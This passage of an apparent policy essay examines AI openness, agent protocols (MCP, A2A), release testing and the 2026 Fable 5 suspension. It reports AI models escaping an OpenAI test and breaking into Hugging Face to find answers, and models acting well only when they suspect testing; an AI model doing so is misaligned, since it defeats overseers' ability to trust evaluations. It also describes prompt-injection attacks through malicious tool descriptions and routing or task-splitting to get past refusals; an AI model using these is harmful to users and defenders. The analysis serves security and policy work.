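The position paper's much smaller figure of 3,500 times is based on counting text and assumes that people write about 150 trillion tokens a day. The paper also states that email and instant messages alone produce 1,850 trillion tokens a day. The two daily figures cannot both be right, because email and instant messages are only part of what people write. Even the higher one would give only about 34,000 times a training set of 20 trillion tokens.

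Much of that text is small talk, spam or repetition, and many people would refuse to share their private messages on any terms. The next table multiplies the paper's figure of 3,500 by invented shares for how much of the text would be useful for training a model and how much its owners would release.

| Useful share | Share that owners would release | Gain over the largest training sets |
|---|---|---|
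| 10% | 50% | 175 times |
| 10% | 10% | 35 times |
| 1% | 10% | 3.5 times |

A 35-fold gain would still be very large. By comparison, Trask and Strahm's figures show Meta's training data only about doubling between Llama 3 and Llama 4 Behemoth. The table also leaves out older archives, as well as images and scientific measurements that could be worth more than text.

The quality of private data supports Trask and Strahm's argument better than its volume does. Companies and hospitals depend on their records, so they have reason to keep them accurate. A few million well-labelled scans might improve cancer detection more than a year of the world's email would. A handful of hospitals could try attribution-based control for a purpose like that without waiting for a global network.

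Developers could not train on a million times more data. Trask and Strahm themselves observe that 10 to 100 times more data would take 10 to 100 times more computing power. A network would have to leave most of the data where it is and consult a small part of it for each question. Every answer would then depend on live connections to computers that many organisations run with varying care.

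## Whether connecting AI systems makes them safer or easier to attack

A network like OpenMined's would need AI systems from different organisations to exchange requests constantly. Many systems already do this through shared protocols, which make it easier to change suppliers and let developers fix a flaw once for everyone. But the protocols also give attackers more ways in and don't stop people misusing a capable model. Connecting systems is therefore a weak safety measure by itself. It helps most when systems also exchange something the other side can check, such as proof of who is making a request.

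### One request, step by step

Two protocols do most of this work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent hand a job to another. Suppose a hospital's security agent finds a suspicious file and wants a specialist firm's agent to explain what it does. Going by the descriptions of the two protocols in Ghumare (2026), *A2A v1.0*, and Model Context Protocol (2026), the exchange would run roughly like this:

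1. The hospital's agent downloads the firm's "agent card" from a fixed address on the firm's website. The card lists what the firm's agent can do, where to send requests and how to log in.
2. The hospital's agent picks the first connection method on the card that it supports, logs in, and sends the file with its question.
3. The firm's agent opens a task, gives it a number and reports that it is working. If it needs more information, it marks the task "input required" and waits.
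4. To look up the file, the firm's agent uses MCP to ask a malware database which tools it offers. The reply includes a description of each tool, written for a model to read.
5. The firm's agent sends another MCP request, which names the operation (calling a tool), the tool (say, "search") and what to search for. The database returns what it found.
6. The firm's agent sends back a written analysis and marks the task complete.

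Through A2A, the hospital sees the agent's card, the state of the task and the result, but not the firm's model, tools or memory. This protects the firm's trade secrets, but the hospital also cannot see whether the firm passed the file to a third company.

Rival companies now share control of both protocols. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation with contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, and MCP was one of its first projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A2A joined in August 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). By October the foundation had 305 members. In September it reported that MCP's main software kits were downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, though download counts usually include automatic reinstallations.

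### What the protocols leave out

The hospital and the firm can complete all six steps without settling several things that matter for safety.

| Missing piece | What the protocols offer | What stays unsettled in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Ordinary web logins, and a card that its publisher can sign | Whether the hospital's agent is acting for an employee or an intruder |
| Permission | Login tokens that can limit what a program may do | Whether the hospital may share the file, which could contain patient data |
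| Provenance | Labels that link the steps of a request | Which model and which sources produced the analysis |
| Liability | Nothing | Who pays if the analysis is wrong and the hospital deletes a vital program |

Some of these gaps are deliberate. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A relies on existing web logins and lets other protocols handle identity. That saves developers from building their own login systems, but a login doesn't prove that an agent is safe or reliable. Neither does a valid signature on an agent card, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*. The signature establishes only who signed the card and that nobody has altered it.

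The US National Security Agency (NSA) is more critical of MCP. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), written in May about the version then current, found that many developers left out logins. Those who included them often failed to separate permission to read data from permission to change or delete it. Many systems kept few records or none, which makes a break-in hard to investigate. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, MCP's own developers warn in the specification that the protocol cannot enforce consent, privacy or the safety of tools.

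Liability is the hardest gap for engineers to fill. OpenMined imagines a European recruitment service that uses a Chinese open-weight model to read applications, an American hosted model to assess some candidates and a European model to check the rankings. Under guidelines that the European Commission drafted in May, regulators would treat the whole arrangement as one system when deciding whether it is high-risk. The draft does not divide responsibility among the companies if a candidate is treated unfairly. A log could help a court identify which model caused the error, but the court would still need a rule about who pays.

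Standards bodies have begun work on identity and provenance. In February, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out plans for industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. The centre in charge, CAISI, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, NIST staff published principles for systems that manage agents' identities (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*). That month, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) also recommended that organisations training or testing advanced agents keep and analyse evidence of incidents, though the practices are voluntary.

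The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has struggled to agree on what to standardise. At a meeting in Vienna in July, participants considered a proposal for a group on agent communication. The trade publication Forkast had reported beforehand that the group would write a protocol for long two-way sessions between agents and coordinate with MCP and A2A. Hayes (2026) reports in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* that participants strongly supported having a group but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. The show of hands was not binding, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026).

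Two narrower efforts are closer to what the hospital needs. In May 2026, IETF participants proposed a standard way to record which agent acted, on whose behalf, with what permission and what it did. The IETF has also formed a working group on how automated programs prove their identity to websites, but its charter excludes the identity of the person a program acts for, which is what a provider most needs to know when deciding whether to help with attack code.

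The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has an older specification called Trace Context. It gives a request a number that each system passes on, so an engineer can later connect the hospital's question to the database search. MCP now specifies where this number goes. A dishonest participant could change the number or leave it out, so it is much more useful for finding faults than for proving who caused them deliberately.

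### What a common connection improves

If ten AI applications each need to use fifty tools, developers without a standard would have to write 10 × 50 = 500 connectors. With a standard, they need 10 + 50 = 60, because each application and each tool has to support the protocol only once. A company can then change its AI supplier and keep its tools. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) suggests that having both protocols in one foundation could help businesses choose suppliers by cost, speed and performance.

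Many companies already spread their work across several AI models. OpenMined cites a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers in which 37% used five or more. A second supplier is a useful backup if the first has an outage or refuses a request. It offers less protection against mistakes, because separately built models share some of the same weaknesses, according to research OpenMined also cites.

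A common connection also reduces duplicated safety work. Since July 2026, MCP has required every request sent over the web to name its operation and tool in a header, outside the main message. Servers must reject the request if the header and message do not match. This lets a company install one checkpoint that blocks, for example, every request to delete files, whichever supplier's agent sent it. François and colleagues complain that safety tools do not work together, and that problem seems fixable in this way.

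Easier switching does not reliably make suppliers more careful, though, because it helps customers who dislike safeguards leave a careful supplier as well as helping hospitals leave one with poor security. Neither protocol changes what a capable model will do for a criminal. MCP would carry a search for unpatched hospital computers just as it would a search for train times, and a criminal's agent becomes more useful when it can reach more tools.

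### More ways in

Connected agents are easy to attack because a language model processes instructions and data as the same kind of text. A tool's description or a search result can contain an instruction to do something else, and the model may follow it. An isolated chatbot that did so would give a bad answer, but an agent with access to someone's email could send the contents to a stranger.

NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool and to a malicious tool on another server. The two servers had no direct connection, but the malicious tool's description led the agent to hand over WhatsApp messages. That description was harmless when the user installed the tool and was replaced with a malicious one after the tool's second use. In another case NSA describes, users had given an agent's tools access to all their GitHub projects, so a compromised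 tool could copy material from private projects into public ones. NSA also reports that attackers gave their tools the same names as legitimate ones, which led some systems to load the attackers' code.

Every added server increases the number of these routes. If an agent uses n servers and any of them might influence what it does with any other, there are n(n − 1) routes. Five servers give 20 routes and twenty give 380. Most will be harmless, but a company that checks each server by itself will miss an attack that depends on two of them.

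Measured rates are scarce, and the NSA gives none. Forkast reports that in June the security company Tenet Security disclosed an attack that takes over coding agents through a connected service, such as the error-tracking tool Sentry. It succeeded 85% of the time across major products, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. The agents seem to have had little resistance to this attack, but the figure doesn't measure how often criminals use it or how often it would work against agents with tighter permissions.

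Developers can remove some weaknesses by changing the protocol. Before July, an application opened a session with an MCP server and attached the session's number to every later request, so anyone who stole the number could impersonate the application. In the current version, each request carries everything the server needs, so there is no session number to steal. Servers may now ask the user a question only while handling a request from that user's application. The security company Akamai lists stolen sessions and unsolicited questions among the risks that the new version reduces or eliminates. Some of A2A's rules are similarly specific. An agent that sends progress reports to an address chosen by a customer should refuse addresses on private networks, so that the customer cannot use it to reach machines inside another company.

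Other repairs are less complete than announced. An attacker can trick an application that uses many login servers into sending one server's login code to another. The new version of MCP requires applications to check the name of the server that issued the code, and the Agentic AI Foundation says this "closes an entire class of mix-up attacks". But Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that applications have to check the name only when the login server supplies one. MCP's developers plan to require applications to reject replies without a name in a future version. Tabata also notes that ordinary web logins have used such checks for years, which makes their absence from MCP more surprising.

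As these repairs show, the main security advantage of a shared protocol is that developers can fix a design flaw once for every product that upgrades. With 500 private connectors, they might have to find and fix the same flaw 500 times. However, the NSA warns that many popular MCP servers are no longer maintained, and those will not upgrade. A standard also makes connections easier to add, so people add more of them. The larger number may make a company easier to attack overall, even if each connection is safer than a custom-built one.

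No change to the message format will stop a model from following malicious instructions. Most of the NSA's advice is therefore about limiting the damage by running each tool in isolation, giving it as little access as possible, treating its output as untrusted, and signing messages and making them expire. In *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) had already found that existing standards lacked adequate rules for delegation, consent and authentication. Hardware attestation could also prove which code a server is running, though the Agentic AI Foundation acknowledges that it has limits.

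### The least restricted model in the pool

OpenMined admits that users of a system with several models can avoid safeguards by choosing the least restricted one. A router, which is a program that chooses a model for each request, usually by price, speed or ability, may do this for them. Some routers send a request to a second model when the first gives an inadequate answer, and a router that treats a refusal as inadequate will keep forwarding the request until a model complies.

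If the models in a pool refuse independently, and model i refuses a share rᵢ of harmful requests, the share that at least one model answers is

1 − r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If the models' refusals overlap as much as possible, the share depends only on the most permissive model. The refusal rates in the table are invented.

| Pool | Harmful requests answered if refusals overlap | If refusals are independent |
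|---|---|---|
| One model that refuses 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Five models that each refuse 99% | 1% | 5% |
| Four that refuse 99% and one that refuses 60% | 40% | 42% |

Adding a strict model never makes the pool safer, and a single permissive model undoes most of the protection the strict ones provide. The calculation treats every answer as equally useful, so it overstates the danger when the permissive model is much less capable. A user can partly make up for the weaker model by sending the difficult but innocent-looking parts of the work to a strong hosted model and the openly malicious parts to the permissive one, in which case neither provider would see the whole plan.

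Routing adds little to the danger from a skilled attacker, who can already download an open-weight model and open accounts with several companies. It adds more to the danger from someone who would otherwise have given up after one refusal. It helps honest users in the same way, by finding another model when one refuses. A router could have taken only seconds to find Hugging Face's staff a model that would read their logs.

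The company that runs a router could apply one filter to every request before it reaches any model. The pool would then be about as strict as the filter, but the company would become the kind of gatekeeper that OpenMined objects to, and anyone could avoid the filter by running their own router. It would be better for defenders if each request carried the kind of credential described earlier, because a strict model could then accept the request and there would be less need to send it to a permissive one.

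### Web encryption and its public logs

Krikorian compares the choice facing AI developers to the one developers faced on the early web, when they preferred the open standards HTML and HTTP to closed services such as AOL. But the early web was not secure, even though it was open, because anyone who controlled the network between a reader and a website could read or change the pages. The NSA also compares MCP to early web protocols, whose designers left much of the security for later.

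The remedy was HTTPS, which encrypts the connection and uses a certificate to show that the browser has reached the right site. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates. For years, this system was weak because any authority could issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran.

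Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of certificates. A log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash represents the whole log. Anyone can check that a certificate is in the log by asking for one neighbouring hash at each level. A log of a billion certificates has about 30 levels, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion, so the check needs only about 30 hashes. If the log's operator secretly altered an old entry, the final hash would change and outsiders could notice.

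The logs don't prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they make it likely that the site's owner will find out. In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's sites without permission. Chrome, Google's browser, later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. Since 2018, Chrome has required new certificates from public authorities to appear in the logs.

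Access to encryption widened over the same period. The non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically in late 2015, and the encrypted share of pages that Firefox users loaded rose from about 40% to about 80% within five years. More people could run a secure site, readers had more privacy, and outsiders could inspect the certificate authorities' work. In this case, standards removed an artificial trade-off, though with a small drawback, because the logs also reveal the names of some sites that companies would rather keep private.

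HTTPS worked because the reader and the website both wanted protection from a third party, and because a browser can check a signature and a log entry in a fraction of a second without judging anyone's intentions. In AI misuse, the danger is often the user, and an encrypted connection protects that user's requests as well as anyone else's. A certificate also doesn't show that a site is honest. By 2020, most phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used HTTPS too.

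Public logs would help with some narrower problems with agents. If tool makers had to publish every description of their tools in a log, an agent could refuse any description missing from it, and researchers could look for malicious ones. The WhatsApp attack would have been harder to hide, because the log would have publicly recorded the switch from a harmless description to a malicious one. The issuers of defenders' credentials could also publish their decisions in coded form, so auditors could look for careless approvals without revealing which companies were dealing with a break-in.

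### Messaging across company borders

The European Union tried to open up secure messaging services through its Digital Markets Act, which requires a large service to exchange messages with smaller rivals that ask for a connection. This requirement took effect for Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger in March 2024. It first covered text messages and files sent between two people, with group chats and then calls to follow. The large service must also preserve the level of security it gives its own users, including end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message.

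Messages between two companies' apps could technically be encrypted. Meta asked rivals to use the Signal protocol, which WhatsApp already used, or show that their own method was equally secure. Meta controls the app at both ends of an ordinary WhatsApp conversation, but it warned that it could not guarantee what another company's app would do with a decrypted message. Each company would also learn something about who was writing to whom.

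Few rivals wanted to connect. Signal and Threema, two services known for privacy, declined because they expected it to weaken their users' protection. Meta announced the first connections in November 2025, about twenty months after the duty began. They were with two little-known apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, and WhatsApp users had to opt in. The law had kept the encryption intact but had given most people hardly any more choice.

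HTTPS only has to protect the connection, because someone who visits a bank's website has chosen to deal with the bank and expects it to read what they type. But someone who sends a WhatsApp message to a friend on another service has to rely on an app that the friend chose. Companies also lost no customers by adopting HTTPS, whereas under the messaging rules, Meta was asked to write the technical terms on which its competitors could reach its users.

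Much like the WhatsApp user, the hospital in the earlier example depends on the firm's security once the firm's agent has the file. But AI providers have one advantage over messaging companies, which should be unable to read the messages they carry. A hosted model has to process a request to answer it, so its provider can apply its own safeguards to requests from another company's agent, just as it does to requests from its own customers.

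Preserving the level of safeguards would be much harder to define than preserving encryption. Two companies can agree on an encryption method and test whether both apps follow it, but AI companies disagree about which requests for attack code are acceptable. Z.ai's model answers many that Claude refuses. If the EU applied its messaging rule to AI, it would first have to decide which company's limits apply when a request passes from one company's system to another's. Applying the stricter limits would block some defenders, while applying the looser ones would help some attackers.

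## Whether shared tests can settle which models are safe to release

AI companies and governments disagree about how dangerous whole models are, and about which requests a model should answer. This can make the trade-off between safety and openness look worse than it is. If a government cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, it may restrict a harmless one, and users lose access without becoming any safer. Developers may also publish a dangerous model because they cannot tell that it is dangerous. A shared test could prevent some of these mistakes, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

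### What a release test has to specify

Two laboratories could test the same model honestly and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is safe to release. To avoid this, they would have to agree on six things. The last column of the table describes how British and American government institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

| Part of the test | What the laboratories must agree on | Kimi K3 |
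|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might cause what harm | Somebody uses the model to attack software or a company network |
| Tasks | What the model has to do | Exploit 41 known flaws, and break into one simulated network |
| Effort | How hard testers try to get good results | Ten runs of up to 100 million tokens on the network |
| Modification | Whether testers retrain the model first | None described |
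| Comparison | What attackers can already use | GLM-5.2 and the leading American models |
| Threshold | Which result counts against release | None |

A test built around one threat can miss another. In June, OpenAI said its new GPT-5.6 Sol was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Although OpenAI had placed it below that threshold, Sol was one of the models that got out of an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face in July.

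Effort matters because attackers with their own copy of a model can try as often as they like. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts will almost always fail a test that allows only one, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19, so a hundred attempts would cost about $120.

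Whether testers should modify the model depends on how the developer plans to release it. For a hosted model, they need to test the product with its filters on and see how easily people can get round them. For an open-weight model, they should assume somebody will remove the safeguards, so they should retrain the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. NIST found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) than other Chinese open-weight models, but that resistance matters little to the decision whether to publish the weights.

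To estimate the marginal risk of releasing a model, evaluators can compare its score with that of the best model the attackers in question can already get. UK AISI / CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June. Publishing Kimi K3 would therefore raise the best score among models attackers could download by eight percentage points. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had scored 57.2%, but criminals could not download it, so using it as the baseline would understate the risk of publishing Kimi K3.

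The same score can lead to opposite decisions under different rules. Kimi K3 would pass if governments allowed developers to publish any model within ten points of the best one already available for download, but it would fail if they barred every model that scored above 30%. The ten-point rule becomes looser with each release, because each raises the level for the next. Five releases, each ten points better than the last, would take the best downloadable model from 24% to 74% without breaking the rule. A fixed limit avoids this, but it can stop a developer from publishing capabilities that attackers already have. A regulator could combine the two by applying the ten-point rule only below a fixed ceiling.

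### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their results on 23 July, while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. By contrast, NIST reports that CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai had published it. A gap between the hosted launch and the release of the weights, even one of only eleven days, therefore gives outsiders a chance to find dangers before the weights are public.

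UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it access. Four closed models had already completed the same simulated attack, and the two institutes observed that the ability was no longer confined to a small set of models. Defenders can use this warning whether or not a developer publishes its model.

The results are imprecise. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one run out of ten, which is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. It never managed to run code of its own choosing in the 41 ExploitBench tasks, which is stronger evidence and suggests a success rate below about 7% on similar tasks. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so they gave that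 estimate a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models.

They offered no opinion on whether Moonshot should publish the weights, and neither government could have ordered a Chinese company not to. The test gave Moonshot and everybody else better information, but the decision was still Moonshot's.

### Common software and Europe's size limit

Shared software makes a test easier to repeat. AISI publishes a free program called Inspect, in which testers specify the tasks, how the model should work on them and how to score the results, so that another laboratory can run the same test. Carnegie Mellon University has made ExploitBench public, so American, British and Japanese officials and Z.ai itself could all use it. But even a shared benchmark leaves testers with choices. GLM-5.3's score rose more than thirteenfold after the Japanese institute changed three settings. A standard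 would have to fix such settings or require testers to try several and report the best result.

The European Union starts with a measure that requires no test of the model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common rule of thumb for the total is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

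A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ to train on 20 trillion, which is above it. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, and can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

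Below the line, the Act exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence from some of its documentation requirements, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Above it, the exemption ends, and the developer has to test the model (including by trying to defeat its safeguards), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties suit hosted models better than published ones. A developer that has published its weights may never hear about an incident involving somebody else's copy, and protecting the weights against theft makes little sense once anyone can download them.

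Developers can calculate in advance whether a model will exceed the EU AI Act's threshold. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the Act's public criteria with the classified American ones. But the number of training operations is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Filtering out material on biological weapons makes a model safer but hardly changes the count. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 have the same base, so their counts may be similar, but GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench.

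Modified models are another weak point. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The EU's threshold is therefore best understood as a way to choose which models need testing. The Act sets no test score above which a developer must keep its weights private.

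### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Next Web reports that a draft US executive order would have required developers to submit their models for a 90-day review before release. President Trump rejected the draft on 21 May, worried that it would weaken America's lead. The order he signed on 2 June asks companies to submit their models voluntarily for up to 30 days. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause stating that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after the signing, the government used a different power to take two models off the market.

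Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. On 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. The export order against foreign users followed the next evening, and Anthropic complied by shutting out all users.

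Nobody disputed that Fable 5 had given Amazon's researchers help that its filters were meant to block, but people disagreed about how much that mattered. Anthropic asked the security specialist Katie Moussouris to review Amazon's report. She found that Fable 5 had refused to check some code for security problems but had found flaws in it when asked to fix it. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports her view that defenders need this kind of help and that blocking it would only weaken the model for them. About a hundred security professionals signed a letter asking the government to withdraw the order.

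Anthropic then ran its own comparison, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Amazon's report contained one working demonstration of an attack, which all eight other models Anthropic tried could also produce.

Officials described the same events very differently. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, David Sacks said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none was as capable as Mythos. The government also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the technique, but Nolan notes that the basis for this was unclear, and Anthropic said officials had never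 raised it.

The two sides were measuring different things. Anthropic compared the help that Amazon's researchers got with the help available from other models, and found no difference. Officials compared the whole model with other models, found it more capable than any of them, and so treated any weakness in its filters as serious. Anthropic had the better evidence about the particular technique. It ran the comparison itself and chose the outside reviewer, but the government published no evidence. Officials were still reasonably concerned about what somebody might find next. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of attacks, but admitted that somebody would probably find one eventually.

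The government let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic's comparison was right, honest users lost the model for over two weeks and then faced more refusals, while attackers lost nothing they could not get elsewhere. This trade-off looks artificial, and an agreed test of how serious a jailbreak is might have avoided it.

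### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic has since drafted such a test with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to discover. The total gives a severity from 0 to 4. Raters may raise the severity if they think the scoring missed something, but may not lower it.

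If a jailbreak takes attackers no further than existing tools do, the scoring stops at 0. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. It would now score 0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would presumably score 0 too, even though it was easy to reproduce.

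The software industry already has a shared scale for the severity of flaws, and a similar one for jailbreaks would have given Anthropic and the government something more specific to argue about in June. Officials might still have distrusted a scale drafted by the companies whose products it grades. Like the ten-point rule, it also has a moving baseline, so as ordinary models become better at hacking, jailbreaks that once counted as severe will score lower even though the attacks they enable do just as much damage. The scale helps little with decisions about publishing weights, because people who have the weights do not need a jailbreak.

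### A review framework that few people have read

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved, and said this should not become the long-term default, AsiaOne reported. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing who got access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The review was officially voluntary, but companies had just seen what could happen to a model that officials disliked. One person familiar with the events described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

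The administration finished its review framework by its deadline of 1 August. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). A few days later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one detail, that the framework would not apply to those models.

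An exemption like that is reasonable if the exempt models are weak, but if it depends on price and openness alone, it exempts the models whose release nobody can reverse. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published later that month after a two-week delay, showed that a cheap downloadable model can also be dangerous. The American government could not have forced Z.ai to take part, but an American company might publish a similar model.

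In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Officials had shown it to selected technology companies but generally not to smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The groups argued that this entrenches the largest laboratories. They have a good case, because a company that knows the threshold can design its model and safeguards to meet it, while a competitor that has not seen the framework has to guess. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, found that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and could not establish which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

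Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the NSA both sets the classified threshold and decides which models exceed it. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests independently. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict work for outsiders, so they would not depend on money from the companies they assessed. Officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, which is a drawback when the whole review lasts at most 30 days.

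The government has a good reason to keep its test questions classified. If it published them, developers could train their models on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worry it most. But it could still publish the threats it considers, how much effort its testers make, the models it uses for comparison and at least the general form of the threshold. Google DeepMind's trial with AVERI has shown that evaluators can test a hosted model without revealing their questions to its developer.

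The government has since made some progress. On 3 December, the heads of its AI task force and leaders of AI companies set deadlines for four goals in an agreement between them, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are supposed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The agreement is not binding, and the findings will be hard to compare unless the auditors use the same tests.

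### What a good test would still miss

Tests can underestimate what a model can do, and people who download it can keep improving their methods for years after testing ends. A release test for open weights therefore needs a margin for later improvements, and nobody knows how large that margin should be.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found had become more common. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass and then cause harm in ordinary use, and one that deliberately does badly could hide an ability. Retraining the model on the test tasks may reveal a hidden ability, which is another reason to let testers modify it. Test awareness can also raise scores. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test, and a model that finds the answers will look more capable than it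 is.

Testers can learn very little about a model's biological risks from its hacking results. They can build a company network and let a model attack it, but they cannot safely let one help somebody make a pathogen, so they have to rely on exam questions and harmless laboratory work. Developers can also remove biological knowledge from the training data without removing programming skill, so a model could be dangerous in one field and harmless in the other. The British and American test of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. The benchmark that the June order calls for measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model could fall below the American threshold and still know a great deal about viruses.

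Even with perfect measurements, people would disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose every tester agreed that publishing a certain model would save defenders $300 million a year and add a 1% yearly chance of an attack costing $20 billion. The expected loss is $200 million a year, so publishing would bring a net gain of $100 million a year on average. A government that could not afford to lose $20 billion might still refuse. The hospitals that would suffer the attack might also object if most of the savings went to software companies. Another government could approve the release based on the same figures, and people everywhere could then download the model.

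## Who would write the standards and whether closed companies would adopt them

A standard for release tests, defenders' credentials or signed answers cannot ease any trade-off until companies use it. Whether they would depends partly on why they keep their systems closed. A company that closes its systems for safety should welcome a standard that prevents the same harm with fewer restrictions, but one that profits because customers find it hard to leave has good reason to resist. Most companies probably have both motives. Safety may explain much of how they treat their newest models, but it doesn't explain well why they close the software around those models.

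### Safety or profit

Closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech cited in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). For the same amount of use, a closed model therefore earns about six times as much as an open one (96/80 ÷ 4/20 = 6). Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can run the model and compete on price. A company that published its best model could lose much of that income even if the model were harmless, and it would also show competitors how it had designed the model.

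Companies that publish older models and keep the newest closed could be doing so for safety or commercial reasons. OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because the model was behind the best closed ones, and launched its stronger GPT-5 two days later, according to AI Frontiers. Meta, which had long promoted open models, delayed its largest one and cited "novel safety concerns". A company's newest model is usually its most dangerous and its most valuable, so we can infer little from this pattern about why the company keeps it closed.

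PitchBook's investment analysis *Anthropic* (2026) describes the programming tool Claude Code as the company's main protection against competitors. It puts Claude Code's yearly revenue at more than $2.5 billion and its share of the business market for AI coding at 54%. PitchBook expects a lead on benchmarks to lose half its value in six to twelve months, but does not expect the cost of switching suppliers to fade similarly. If PitchBook is right, companies have more reason to close the software around their models as open models catch up.

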